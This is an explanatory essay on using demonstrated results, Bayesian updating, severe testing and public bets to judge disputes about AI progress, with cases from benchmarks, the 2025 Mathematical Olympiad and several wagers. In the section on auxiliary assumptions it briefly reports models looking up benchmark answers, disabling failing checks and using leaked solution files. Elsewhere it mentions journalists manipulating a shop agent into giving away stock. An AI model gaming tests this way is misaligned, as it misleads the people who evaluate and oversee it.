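# Using demonstrated results to settle disputes about AI progress

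## The disputes about AI progress and how a result bears on them

People disagree about whether AI systems are becoming more capable, how fast they are improving, and how much the gains matter outside tests. They cite several kinds of evidence. Companies and outside testers publish scores on standard sets of tasks. AI systems produce things that a doubter can inspect, such as a working program or a mathematical proof. Economists and employers measure what happens when people use the systems at work. Any of these results can be strong evidence for one claim about AI and nearly worthless for another, depending largely on how likely the result would have been if the claim were false.

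A *model* is the trained program at the centre of an AI system. The *harness*, which some researchers call a scaffold, is the software around the model during a test. It supplies tools and memory and manages the text that the model works from. Model and harness together can act as an *agent*, a system that takes many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. *Capability* is what a system can do under stated conditions, as distinct from what it usually does. *Elicitation* is the effort to get a model's best performance through prompts, tools, settings and repeated attempts.

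### Four claims that people run together

Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, describes three related views common among people who work on AI safety: that AI will soon automate most of the work of building better AI, that systems far beyond human ability will quickly follow, and that these systems will transform the world shortly after they arrive. Williams notes that each view combines a claim about the direction of change with claims about its speed and scale. Someone can accept the direction and reject the speed, and evidence for one may have no bearing on the other.

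Some disputes also arise because people mean different things by "intelligence." Nguyen's *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* contrasts researchers who thought OpenAI's GPT-4 could reasonably count as an early form of artificial general intelligence with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, who said current systems were less smart than a household cat. Nguyen reads the researchers as judging performance and LeCun as judging reasoning.

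The simplest claim in these disputes is that AI systems can do more than before. In *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues had an agent build a simple iPhone app and publish it through Apple's App Store, which meant signing the app, putting a privacy policy on a web page, filling in forms and passing review. The agent published the app, but it forgot where the right credentials were and invented a phone number for the review. One of these errors needed a person to step in. This result shows that an agent can do the job with slight help. Showing that AI systems can do more than before also requires an older model that fails at the same job with a comparable harness and comparable effort. Without that comparison, an older model might have managed the job if anyone had tried.

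A claim about pace is harder to support, because a single achievement, however large, can't show that progress is accelerating. On 5 November 2026 an outside group released an analysis of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that the analysis found development to be around twice as fast as a year earlier. The next day Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argued from a report by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic had already crossed a threshold in its own safety policy. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the investigation. The policy also refers to a doubling, but relative to the fastest sustained rate of progress before AI contributed much to AI research. It also requires that automation by AI, rather than growth in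 computing power, be a plausible cause. Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, doubts that AI improving AI will set off a runaway acceleration. To bear on this dispute, a result must include a series of measurements on one scale, long enough to compare one period's rate with another's, and some way of separating the causes.

Some researchers also claim that the gains are general and reach beyond the tasks tested. The GPT-4 researchers whom Nguyen cites based their case on breadth. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell is more doubtful in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), where she discusses why AI does not think or reason as humans do and how researchers could measure it better. Results on tasks that a model's makers could not have prepared it for bear most directly on generality. Some evidence of this kind exists for older systems.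 In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt describes ImageNot, a dataset that researchers built to differ as much as possible from ImageNet, the benchmark behind the image-recognition advances of the 2010s. When they retrained the main ImageNet-era designs on ImageNot from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Accuracy figures, however, do not carry over even between similar datasets. A benchmark can therefore support the claim that one design is better than another well beyond its own tasks, without indicating how often either will be right elsewhere. Hardt warns that rankings are not as stable on the many-task benchmarks now used for language models.

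The remaining claim is that AI is useful in practice. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever called it "very confusing" that models did so well on hard tests while their economic impact seemed far behind, though he expected that impact to become very strong. The gap may exist because the tests overstate what models can do, because firms are slow to adopt capable models, or for some other reason. Another high score would not help distinguish between these explanations, but measuring the results of deployed systems might. For example, a study could compare the hours workers spent on a task, or the code a project's maintainers accepted, with what would have happened without the system.

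### Demonstrated results and the origin of shared tests

A demonstrated result is an outcome that a system actually produced under stated conditions, recorded well enough for a doubter to examine or repeat it. An assertion is a claim made without an outcome to support it. Anthropic's remark to investors, which Cotra quotes, that it "may imminently meet" its acceleration threshold was an assertion, though it might have been correct. An anecdote reports an outcome, such as a programmer's story of a model that found a bug overnight, but nobody knows how often the model failed. In a staged demonstration the performance is real, but the presenter has picked the task, the conditions and often the take, so the audience had little chance of seeing a failure. Kapoor and colleagues make a similar distinction for one-off feats by AI agents. They count a feat as an evaluation if there is public, systematic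 documentation of what the agent did, what the human experts did and how it ended.

For a long time, AI researchers commonly presented their work through staged demonstrations. Senior researchers interviewed for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023) recalled that colleagues judged "toy" systems by how surprising they were; one described the performance metric of the time as "Oh my God it does that? No machine ever did that before." In 1969 John Pierce, an engineer at Bell Laboratories, attacked speech recognition research in an open letter. He accepted that machines recognised about 95 percent of words when the vocabulary was small and the speakers few, but he saw no economically sound use for this, so there was already a dispute about whether capable systems were useful. According to *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), the shared tests of the 1980s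 began as a response to his larger complaint about method, that the glamour of would-be theory had deceived the field when it should have looked at actual performance.

Fred Jelinek at IBM and Charles Wayne at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, were the main figures behind that response, the Common Task Framework. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) recount in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* that DARPA staff had paid for grand promises and needed to know whether anyone was making progress. From the late 1980s everyone worked on the same narrow problem with the same public data, and the organisers scored each system on further data that its builders had not used. Bill Highleyman had sketched many of the principles in a 1959 thesis on handwriting recognition, and had shared the dataset by mail. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) gives TIMIT, a DARPA-funded speech benchmark, as an influential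 early case of the split between training and testing data. Hardt observes that researchers later put test data on the internet, where popular benchmarks draw millions of downloads, even though statistical theory called for locking it away. In Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), he regards benchmarks as fundamentally broken, though not beyond repair. Some evaluators still withhold their test data. NIST, the US standards institute, started its *AI Technology Evaluation* in July 2026, and uses sequestered data to test models that developers volunteer.

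### How far a result should move belief

Hidden test data matter because they make a good score hard to get without the ability. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, expresses this exactly. In its odds form it reads:

P(claim | result) / P(not claim | result) = [P(claim) / P(not claim)] × [P(result | claim) / P(result | not claim)]

The left side is the odds that the claim is true after the result is known. The first bracket is the odds before the result. The second is the *likelihood ratio*, which is how much more probable the result is if the claim is true than if it is false. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, however impressive the result looks.

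Suppose two people are arguing over whether a company's new model is better at programming than its predecessor, and they start at even odds. The numbers are illustrative. The company reports a gain. If the gain is real, such a report is 95% likely. If it is not real, a report is still 60% likely, because the company chose the tests, the harness and which scores to publish, and test questions may have leaked into the training data. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6, so the probability that the gain is real rises from 50% to 61%. Now suppose instead that outsiders run the model on tasks it has never seen. They would find a gain 80% of the time if it is real and 10% of the time if it is not. That ratio is 8, so the probability rises from 50% to 89%.

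| Illustrative result | Chance if the gain is real | Chance if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Belief if the result appears | Belief if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company reports a gain | 95% | 60% | 1.6 | 61% | 11% |
| Outsiders find a gain on unseen tasks | 80% | 10% | 8 | 89% | 18% |

The outside test is the likelier of the two to miss a real gain, and it is still much the better evidence when it finds one. Nor does the 60% figure accuse the company of lying. Every number in its report may be accurate. The trouble is that an accurate report of this sort was fairly likely to appear in any case. By the same arithmetic the company's silence would be more informative than its announcement, since a firm with a real gain would nearly always report it; belief would drop to 11%. (In practice outsiders often can't tell silence from delay.)

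The arithmetic also shows why company announcements seldom end an argument. A sceptic who gives the claim 10% and an enthusiast who gives it 90% would move to 15% and 93% after the company's report, almost as far apart as before. The outside result would move them to 47% and 99%, so the sceptic would now think the claim about as likely as not. Five company reports would outweigh the outside test if they were independent, but they aren't, because the same incentives and choices lie behind all five.

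In real disputes these probabilities aren't given, and people usually disagree about how likely the result would be if the claim were false. You can't get that number from Bayes' rule, but the rule lets two people find out whether they disagree about the claim itself or about how easily the company could have got its score without a real gain. The second question can often be investigated.

The philosopher of science Deborah Mayo sets a minimum condition on evidence in *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2022). If a method was practically guaranteed to find agreement with a claim, and had little or no ability to reveal flaws in it, the agreement is bad evidence and the claim has not been tested at all. A claim passes a *severe test* when it survives a procedure that probably would have exposed its flaws, if it had any. In the illustration, if there were no gain, the outside test would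 show none 90% of the time, compared with 40% for the company's report.

Mayo's example comes from medicine. Between 2007 and 2010, more than 100 patients signed up for trials at Duke University that promised each of them a tailored cancer treatment. The trials relied on a model by Anil Potti and Joseph Nevins that purported to predict which chemotherapy would work for which tumour. The usual safeguard is to build a model on one part of the data and check it on another. A student later revealed that the team had kept only the samples that fitted the model best in that check and had thrown out more than half of the originals, so the model could hardly have failed. When Baggerly and Coombes, two researchers at another cancer centre, applied the same methods with the two parts of the data kept separate, the predictions were no better than chance.

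A claim can be probable but poorly tested. Physicists thought the Higgs particle probable, if not necessary, long before they regarded it as well tested in about 2012. Mayo (2019), in *Severe Testing*, holds that experts so often disagree about statistical reform because some want to know how probable a claim is and others want to know how well it has been tested. The same difference explains some of the cross-talk about AI. Someone may be nearly certain that this year's models are better than last year's and still call a given announcement a bad test of that claim. Some Bayesian statisticians object that Mayo's formal account neglects the research context and how specific a hypothesis's predictions are. They would keep the idea of severity within Bayes' rule, as a reason to value risky predictions. For most arguments about AI progress, the choice between the two schools matters little in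 practice, because both give little weight to a test that a model would have passed even if the claim were false.

### Auxiliary assumptions

Potti responded to the failed replication by saying that his critics had not used his method. A reply of this kind is always possible. The French physicist Pierre Duhem, and later the American philosopher W. V. Quine, pointed out that a hypothesis hardly ever yields a prediction without auxiliary assumptions about the instruments, the conditions and much else. If the predicted result fails to appear, we can infer that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false, but we can't tell which from logic alone.

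When a model scores badly on a test of some kind of office work, someone who believes it can do that work can blame the prompt, the harness or the answer key, and may be right. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from a network of AI evaluation bodies in nine countries and the European Union, lists such faults that testers should expect. The firm hosting a model may run a compressed or misconfigured version of it, or a safeguard may make the model refuse a harmless question. Sceptics can likewise question a high score, since the guide also lists cases in which models looked up benchmark answers online, disabled the checks that their code was failing, or found solution files left in the test environment.

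Freiesleben and Zezulka turn the same logic into a procedure for interpreting scores. They argue that a score supports a conclusion only in combination with further assumptions, and that anyone drawing the conclusion should state those assumptions, gather evidence for and against them, and limit the conclusion to what the evidence supports. Even using a test score to predict the score on more questions of the same kind requires assumptions. It is enough that the test data are independent of the model and that the questions are numerous and drawn independently from one population. Broader conclusions require further assumptions. In the Fragile Families Challenge, a contest in sociology, every model predicted young people's life outcomes badly, and some researchers began to wonder whether such outcomes are unpredictable in principle. Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that researchers can conclude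 this only after ruling out more ordinary explanations, such as too small a sample or important facts that nobody recorded.

It is reasonable to blame an auxiliary assumption for a failure only if that excuse can be tested. For example, if someone blames a faulty harness, they imply that the model will succeed once the harness is repaired, so somebody can repair it and rerun the test. If the model fails again, that excuse is ruled out and the hypothesis is more doubtful than before. Potti's reply did not meet this standard, because he accused his critics of abandoning a method that could not have shown his model to be unreliable.

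### Why success and failure do not weigh the same

A system can do something if it does so under at least one set of achievable conditions, so a single success proves that it can. To prove that it can't, testers would have to rule out every reasonable combination of prompt, harness and budget, and most failures rule out only one. The NAAIMES guide notes that a model's failure with an unsuitable prompt is little evidence of what it could do with a better one. Kapoor and colleagues add that an agent may be stopped by obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested, such as a CAPTCHA. The budget matters too. Nicholas Carlini, an Anthropic researcher, spent about $20,000 on having Claude write a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a machine can run, and the result could compile the Linux kernel. No benchmark can spend that much on each of several hundred tasks, so benchmarks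 report average performance on a modest budget and may miss what a model could do on a large one.

This seems to conflict with the statistician R. A. Fisher's rule, which Mayo quotes, that an isolated result does not count. Fisher considered a phenomenon experimentally demonstrable when we know how to run an experiment that will rarely fail to show it. But he was writing about significance tests, where chance alone can produce an isolated positive. Nobody gets a working compiler by luck, but a guess on a four-option multiple-choice question is right a quarter of the time, so Fisher's rule applies in full to such questions.

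How much a failure counts depends on how hard the testers tried. Suppose an observer is 50% confident that a model has some ability, and a hasty test would reveal the ability only 30% of the time if the model had it. A failure on that test lowers the observer's confidence only to 41%. If a thorough test, by people with the money and motive to succeed, would reveal the ability 95% of the time, a failure lowers that confidence to 5%. So failures can be strong evidence of inability, provided that the testers report their effort along with the outcome. They should also report the date and the model, because later models may succeed where earlier ones failed. In February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, playing Pokémon Red with a very light harness, stayed stuck at one point for nearly 80 hours, but that is very little evidence about what its successors can do.

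A success also proves only that a system can do the specific task it completed. In January 2026 Wilson Lin of the software company Cursor ran hundreds of agents for a week to build a web browser from scratch. They wrote over a million lines of code, and the browser could display simple websites but was far from ready for release. Whether this shows that AI agents can build a browser depends on what the speaker means by "browser". Claims about reliability, unlike claims about capability, are easier to refute than to support. Kapoor and colleagues report that staff at the *Wall Street Journal* talked a Claude-based agent running a small shop into giving all the products away. One such episode is enough to refute a claim that the agent withstands manipulation, while a month of orderly trading would have supported it only slightly.

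### Moving the goalposts

People who are impressed by AI often complain that sceptics change the standard whenever a machine meets it. The complaint has some merit. Nguyen writes that early AI research had no agreed definition of intelligence, and that what counted as intelligence shifted as systems succeeded at tasks that had once been hard. But sometimes people should change their standard because of what a result has taught them, as the example of chess shows.

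For decades many researchers treated chess as a test of machine intelligence, which was reasonable because people seem to need planning and judgement to play it well. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. It did so largely by examining around 200 million positions a second and evaluating them with a formula its engineers had tuned for chess, and it could do nothing else. Inferring general intelligence from strong chess had depended on the assumption that nothing could play at that level without broader powers of thought. Deep Blue was good evidence against that assumption, so people were right to conclude in 1997 that chess had been a poor proxy for general intelligence.

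Anyone who concludes that chess is a poor test of thinking has to grant that a machine can beat the best human at chess. They also have to give up any earlier argument that machines couldn't think because they played chess badly, since chess was an equally poor test then. A person who moves the goalposts does neither. After saying that no machine would ever beat the champion, they announce after the match that real chess involves enjoying the game. Their only reason for the change is that Deep Blue won, and they can't point to anything about how it worked that supports the new requirement.

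Enthusiasts can do this too. Someone who forecasts that AI will double the best pace of research achieved before AI helped, and later claims success because the pace has doubled since last year, has changed the baseline. Replacing a worn-out benchmark is different. The best programs now read the handwritten digits of MNIST, a classic image test, with about 99.87% accuracy. Researchers moved on to harder tests because MNIST could no longer distinguish between good systems, and they could do so without denying that machines can read digits.

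When someone responds to a result by saying that the old test never measured the right thing, observers may be unable to tell whether that person has learned something or is making an excuse. The best guide is what the person said beforehand, so some people in these disputes write down their criteria in advance or bet on them.

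## Agreeing in advance on what would count

People who disagree about AI can agree on a test before anyone knows the result. In a bet, they agree on a claim, a measure, a deadline and usually a judge, and the loser pays. A registered forecast needs only one person, who publishes a probability for a precisely described event so that others can score it later. Both methods make it harder to explain away a result, but the event may still be a poor test of what people disagreed about.

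In 1968 David Levy, a Scottish chess champion, bet the AI researchers John McCarthy and Donald Michie an initial £500 that no computer program would beat him in a match within ten years. The bet needed little drafting, because chess already had agreed rules and a clear way to win. In 1978 Levy won the bet by beating Chess 4.7, one of the strongest programs of the day, though he lost a game to it and said it was far stronger than he had thought possible in 1968. In 1989 another program, Deep Thought, beat him in all four games of a match. The bet covered only the ten years to 1978, so Levy's win was no evidence that computers would never play chess at his level.

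### Writing the terms

Most claims about AI need more careful wording. In August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill and two others bet the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho that AI would soon bring explosive economic growth. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill's side wins if US real GDP per person in any quarter up to the end of 2033 is at least 15% above the highest quarterly figure from at least a year earlier, whatever the cause of the growth.

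The parties chose one official data series and tried to foresee how it could be misleading. They measure growth from the previous peak to exclude rebounds, since returning to the old level after a 15% slump would be growth of almost 18%. They count only humans in the population, in case official statistics ever include AI systems. If a published figure falls between 14.5% and 15.5%, they will rely on the statisticians' third estimate. They have not yet chosen an arbiter for any remaining dispute.

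MacAskill's side staked $60,000 to win $240,000. It would break even if its chance of winning were 60 / (60 + 240), or 20%. MacAskill could therefore have made this bet while giving explosive growth a 30% chance, and Moll while giving it 10%. Both would then think it unlikely, so the bet alone doesn't show that either side expects it.

### An image bet and an early claim of victory

In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander and a reader called Vitor bet on whether AI image generators would soon get better at *compositionality*, the ability to combine the parts of a description in the right relations. There were no official statistics on this. OpenAI's DALL-E 2, which had just come out, was bad at it. When Alexander asked for an astronaut holding a fox that wore lipstick, it put the lipstick on the astronaut. Alexander expected ordinary progress to fix such errors within months, but Vitor thought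 a true solution was "AI-complete", meaning about as hard as building a full artificial intelligence.

*Now I Really Won That AI Bet* gives the terms of Alexander's bet. On 1 June 2025, the two bettors would give the best available model five prompts, including one for a child riding a llama with a bell on its tail, and generate ten images for each. Alexander would win if at least one of the ten images was "correct in every particular" for at least three prompts. The loser would pay $100, and the pseudonymous writer Gwern would judge any disagreement.

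Three months later, Alexander announced in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* that Google's Imagen had already met the condition. Imagen would not generate people, so he had replaced them with robots, which the original terms did not mention. He accepted a robot in a small hat as an attempt at a farmer. After readers protested, the data-labelling company Surge AI had ten of its workers judge each image. Only the prompt for a cat in a top hat clearly passed. The workers split evenly on the best llama picture, partly because they disagreed about whether a globe on the animal's rump was a bell, and none thought any robot looked like a farmer. Alexander agreed to wait out the full term.

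| Date | Model | Prompts met, out of five |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 (Alexander) |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 3 (Alexander); 1 (Surge AI) |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 (Surge AI) |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 (Alexander) |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 (Alexander) |

Gwern agreed in 2025 that Alexander had won, and was willing to count a basketball of doubtful color as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint. Such close calls hardly mattered by then, because GPT-4o had drawn all five scenes on the first try.

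The terms were easier to meet than they look, and Vitor soon decided that counting the best of ten images had been too generous. Suppose a model has a one in ten chance of drawing a scene correctly on each independent attempt. It then has a 65% chance of getting at least one correct image in ten, and about a 77% chance of doing so on at least three of the five prompts. The bet tested whether a model could draw such scenes at all, which is much easier than drawing them reliably. GPT-4o did considerably better than the terms required.

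Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of generative AI, accepted that Alexander had won the bet but not that AI had mastered compositionality. He pointed out in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap* that the prompts had been public for three years, so companies could have trained models on them or on similar ones. He soon found prompts that GPT-4o failed, including one for a row of five characters with a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a three-headed bear. This was the same standard he had set in June 2022, when he wrote that the general ability mattered, not the particular strings of words.

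But Marcus also found that GPT-4o could correctly draw a nightclub scene in which a scientist balanced a red basketball on a blue frisbee. That prompt was new but much like Alexander's, and a model that had learned only the five old ones should have failed it. Alexander reported a failure on a longer prompt about a fox. These informal trials suggest that GPT-4o had gained a real but limited ability to combine parts, and made mistakes when there were many parts or strange ones. Vitor could still maintain that nobody had truly solved the problem, but the terms he accepted didn't test that.

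### Questions written after the model is fixed

Alexander and Vitor could have avoided the argument about leaked prompts by having someone write new ones in June 2025. The economist Bryan Caplan did something like this with his own exams. In January 2023, after ChatGPT earned a D on one of his midterms, he bet the AI forecaster Matthew Barnett that no AI would get A's on at least five of six such exams before 30 January 2029. Within about two months, GPT-4 got an A on the same midterm. Some readers suspected that the training data included the exam and its answers, which Caplan had posted online. He then gave GPT-4 a midterm he had just written, and it got another A. Almost six years before the deadline, Caplan said he expected to lose the bet. He marked the answers himself, but nobody could easily accuse him of generous marking because he stood to lose money if GPT-4 did well.

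Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* that tests should normally use new questions. Traditional machine-learning tests draw their examples from the same source as the training examples, but Sculley and colleagues argue that people now want to know whether a model can handle tasks unlike any it has encountered. A question loses much of its value once a model has trained on it, because a difficult problem is often easy for someone who has already seen the answer, and outsiders can seldom find out what was in the training data. Every major language model they tested had detailed information about the standard test datasets from Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning contests.

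Sculley and colleagues propose treating a test as leaked as soon as anyone posts it online or sends it to a model over a network. Under this rule, a test that everyone can repeat can no longer be trusted, so they would give up exact repetition. Competitions offer a steady supply of new tasks, which many independent teams attempt within a fixed period under an agreed scoring rule. In the strictest version, the teams hand over their finished systems before anyone releases the questions, and the organisers run those systems without internet access. Forecasting contests give even more protection against leaks, because nobody knows the answers when entries close.

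Sculley and colleagues did this work at Kaggle, so they have an interest in the conclusion, but their argument about leaked answers holds regardless. They also show that new questions can give away answers in other ways. In a Kaggle contest to detect artificial signals in radio telescope data, the organisers processed the files one class at a time and left the timestamps on them, so competitors could work out the right answers from the dates. The fake signals were also generated at a lower numerical precision than the real background data, which gave competitors another clue. A new contest is also likely to differ in difficulty from the last one, which makes it hard to tell from the scores how fast models are improving.

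### Gold at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading mathematics contest for school students, sets six new problems each year. In early 2022, Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* recorded a disagreement between him and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two prominent thinkers on the dangers of AI, about whether an AI would win a gold medal in any year from 2022 to 2025. The AI had to be built before the contest and work within its time limits. Christiano put the chance at 8%. Yudkowsky had said at least 16%, which Christiano treated as exactly 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem, normally the sixth, and he wrote a rule in advance for identifying it. They were betting credibility rather than money.

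On 19 July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, for 35 points out of 42. It had hired three former Olympiad medallists to grade the proofs, and they agreed on the score. Two days later Google DeepMind announced that an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think had also scored 35. The Olympiad's own coordinators had graded its proofs by the standards they used for students. People involved in running the contest said that companies should have waited a week after the closing ceremony to avoid overshadowing the students. OpenAI said that it had heard only a request to wait until the ceremony was over.

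The choice of graders mattered because the threshold for gold that year was also 35, so one lost point would have reduced either result to silver. Google did not choose its graders. OpenAI published its proofs, though, so other mathematicians could check whether its graders had been lenient, which removes much of the difference. Outsiders had to trust both companies about everything else, such as how much computing power the model used and how it chose which answer to submit. The Olympiad's organisers confirmed that Google's proofs were correct but did not examine the system behind them.

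Traders on the prediction market Manifold had argued for years over what would count. On the market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano said the main confusion was whether the deadline was the "end of 2025" or before the 2025 contest, since he and Yudkowsky had both used the looser phrase early on. Traders also disagreed about whether a newer model could win by solving the 2024 problems, although the original wording required an AI built before the contest it entered. According to one trader, Christiano had said he would concede if the proofs were in either ordinary or formal language. The price rose to 93% after OpenAI's announcement, and the market resolved to "yes" once Christiano confirmed it. No AI system solved the sixth problem that year, so the event Christiano had given a 4% chance did not happen.

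### How little one event can settle

Yudkowsky had given an AI gold medal a probability of 16% and Christiano had given it 8%, so the win favours Yudkowsky by a likelihood ratio of 2. Christiano called this one bit of credit, a bit being a factor of two. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1 in Christiano's favour, roughly an eighth of a bit. An observer who started out thinking each man equally likely to understand AI better should move to 67% for Yudkowsky after the gold medal, but would have moved only to 52% for Christiano without it. An observer who had trusted Christiano four to one should still trust him two to one. Going from 50% to 95% confidence in Yudkowsky would take more than four independent results with the same likelihood ratio.

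Yudkowsky had also thought gold unlikely, so he was not quite right either. A common way to grade a forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. Christiano scores about 0.85 and Yudkowsky about 0.71, while someone who had said 50% would have scored 0.25.

Even a factor of two is probably too large an update on the wider dispute. The calculation assumes that the two men's probabilities followed from their general views of AI, but each had spent only a few hours on the question. One commenter would have shifted the odds by a factor of 1.05, which moves an observer from 50% to about 51%. Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable not to update much. He had described his forecast in advance as a test of one intuition about a field in which he had never worked. The test had little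 bearing on whether progress is smooth in areas that attract heavy investment, for example, because few people had invested in automated theorem proving. But he thought a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, which also doubles the odds.

Other questions would have suited the dispute better, but Christiano and Yudkowsky could not find one that they clearly disagreed on and that would resolve in time. Christiano expected the world economy to double within some four-year period before any AI catastrophe, and Yudkowsky doubted it. Yudkowsky could hardly have collected on such a bet until just before the catastrophe. A serious limitation of betting is that people tend to bet on contests and benchmarks because these resolve quickly and clearly, even when their real disagreement is about something slower.

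In an *adversarial collaboration*, people who disagree design a study together to search systematically for questions whose answers would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this with 22 people. One group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the other, mostly forecasters with strong records, put it at 0.12%. Together they looked for events before 2030 that would change their estimates most. Neither group's estimates changed much during the study, and they expected one of the best questions to close only about a twentieth of the gap. So even careful people working together may find no single near-term result that would settle a large disagreement.

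Scoring many forecasts avoids part of this problem, provided someone chooses them fairly. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. He found that forecasters with the best records in geopolitics had underestimated AI most, experts had done better, and the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives the opposite impression, since only one of its five settled forecasts came true. But the site collects the loudest predictions, which are often extreme, such as Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Even sober forecasters sometimes expect too much. Epoch AI found that some had predicted scores near 90% for 2025 on SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, when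 the best result was closer to 80%.

The choice of grader also matters. When the State of AI Report graded its own ten predictions from 2025, it recorded two hits, three misses and five "partials", which leaves the overall record open to interpretation.

### Claims that need a judge

Precise terms can produce a result that fits the wording but misses the point. Alexander notes in *Mantic Monday* that prediction-market traders have coined a rude word for someone who predicted events correctly but lost on a technicality. Giving a judge discretion reduces this risk but makes the outcome depend partly on the judge's opinion.

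Marcus agreed on terms in advance when he made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, dated 30 December 2024, lists ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027. The easier tasks include following the plot of a new film and learning almost any new video game within hours. The hardest include writing Pulitzer-calibre books and making Nobel-calibre discoveries with little or no human help. A panel that both men accept will decide, and it may take months and consult anyone it likes. A task that nobody has attempted for commercial reasons can still count if it is feasible at modest cost, and they suggest a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of effort.

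Brundage put up $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000, both for charity, so he needed to be at least 91% confident of winning to expect to break even. In January 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. The odds reflected Brundage's confidence, and both men warned readers not to infer Marcus's confidence from them.

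The mathematics task shows how hard it is to draft such terms. It first required AI to translate arbitrary published proofs into a form that software can check. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns, a note limited the task to proofs that build on existing libraries of formal mathematics and required success on 20 out of 20 papers. Alexander objected more broadly on Astral Codex Ten that Brundage had let Marcus off too easily, because AI could make a Nobel-quality discovery and Marcus could still win if it failed to write a Pulitzer-quality book. By the parties' own count, four of the ten tasks are at the limit of what the best humans can do, so Brundage needs at least two of those four even if AI completes all the others.

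As of December 2026, the bet has about a year left to run. The latest public tally comes from Marcus, who wrote in December 2025 that no system had done more than four of the tasks, and that perhaps none had done any. That count is a year old and comes from one of the parties to the bet, so it is a poor guide to how the judges would rule now.

Litt made his own bet in March 2025, staking $750 against $250 from the AI entrepreneur Tamay Besiroglu that AI would not match the papers in the best mathematics journals by 2030. Under the terms in *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k* (Besiroglu, 2025), the AI had to write number theory papers as good as those in the *Annals of Mathematics*, without mathematical guidance and with at most $100,000 of computing per paper. Litt would be the judge, which works only if Besiroglu trusts him to rule against his own interest.

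Litt conceded the bet in August 2026, days after OpenAI announced new solutions to open mathematical problems, although no AI had yet met the bet's condition. In February, Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026) had quoted him as saying, "I now expect to lose this bet." He told Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills* that he expected an AI to meet the condition very soon. His concession is therefore evidence that an expert sceptic changed his mind, but not that an AI had met the condition.

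People who lose bets often decide afterwards that the test was wrong. Litt also came to think that his test measured less than he had supposed, but he said so while conceding, and he admitted that he had expected progress to be slower. He had imagined that an AI able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them, whereas the models were doing work of that quality in only a small part of mathematics, where their vast knowledge made up for human skills they still lacked.

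## What a benchmark score measures

Litt's mistake, taking one achievement as a sign of a broad ability, is easy to make with benchmark scores too. A score records how a system did on a particular set of questions, but people usually quote it to support a wider claim, such as that the system can reason or do a programmer's job.

*Construct validity* is the degree to which a score is evidence for a wider claim. Psychologists developed the idea in the 1950s for tests of qualities that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI and quotes a 1955 paper by Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl: "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." The further a claim goes beyond what the testers measured, the more support the inference needs.

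A test has *construct validity* if it measures the ability it is meant to measure, and researchers check this in several ways. The test has *content validity* if its questions cover all the important parts of the ability, so a reasoning test made up entirely of algebra would fall short. It has *convergent validity* if models that do well on it also do well on other tests of the same ability, and *discriminant validity* if its scores don't closely track scores on tests of other abilities, such as memory. It has *predictive validity* if its scores can be used to predict how a model will perform later or elsewhere. Specialists disagree about whether all four are parts of construct validity or some are separate from it, but the checks are the same either way. A test can be useful without passing them all. If scores on Olympiad problems reliably predicted accuracy on problems from a linear algebra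 textbook, a buyer could use them to predict that accuracy without knowing what ability they reflect.

### GPQA and "graduate-level reasoning"

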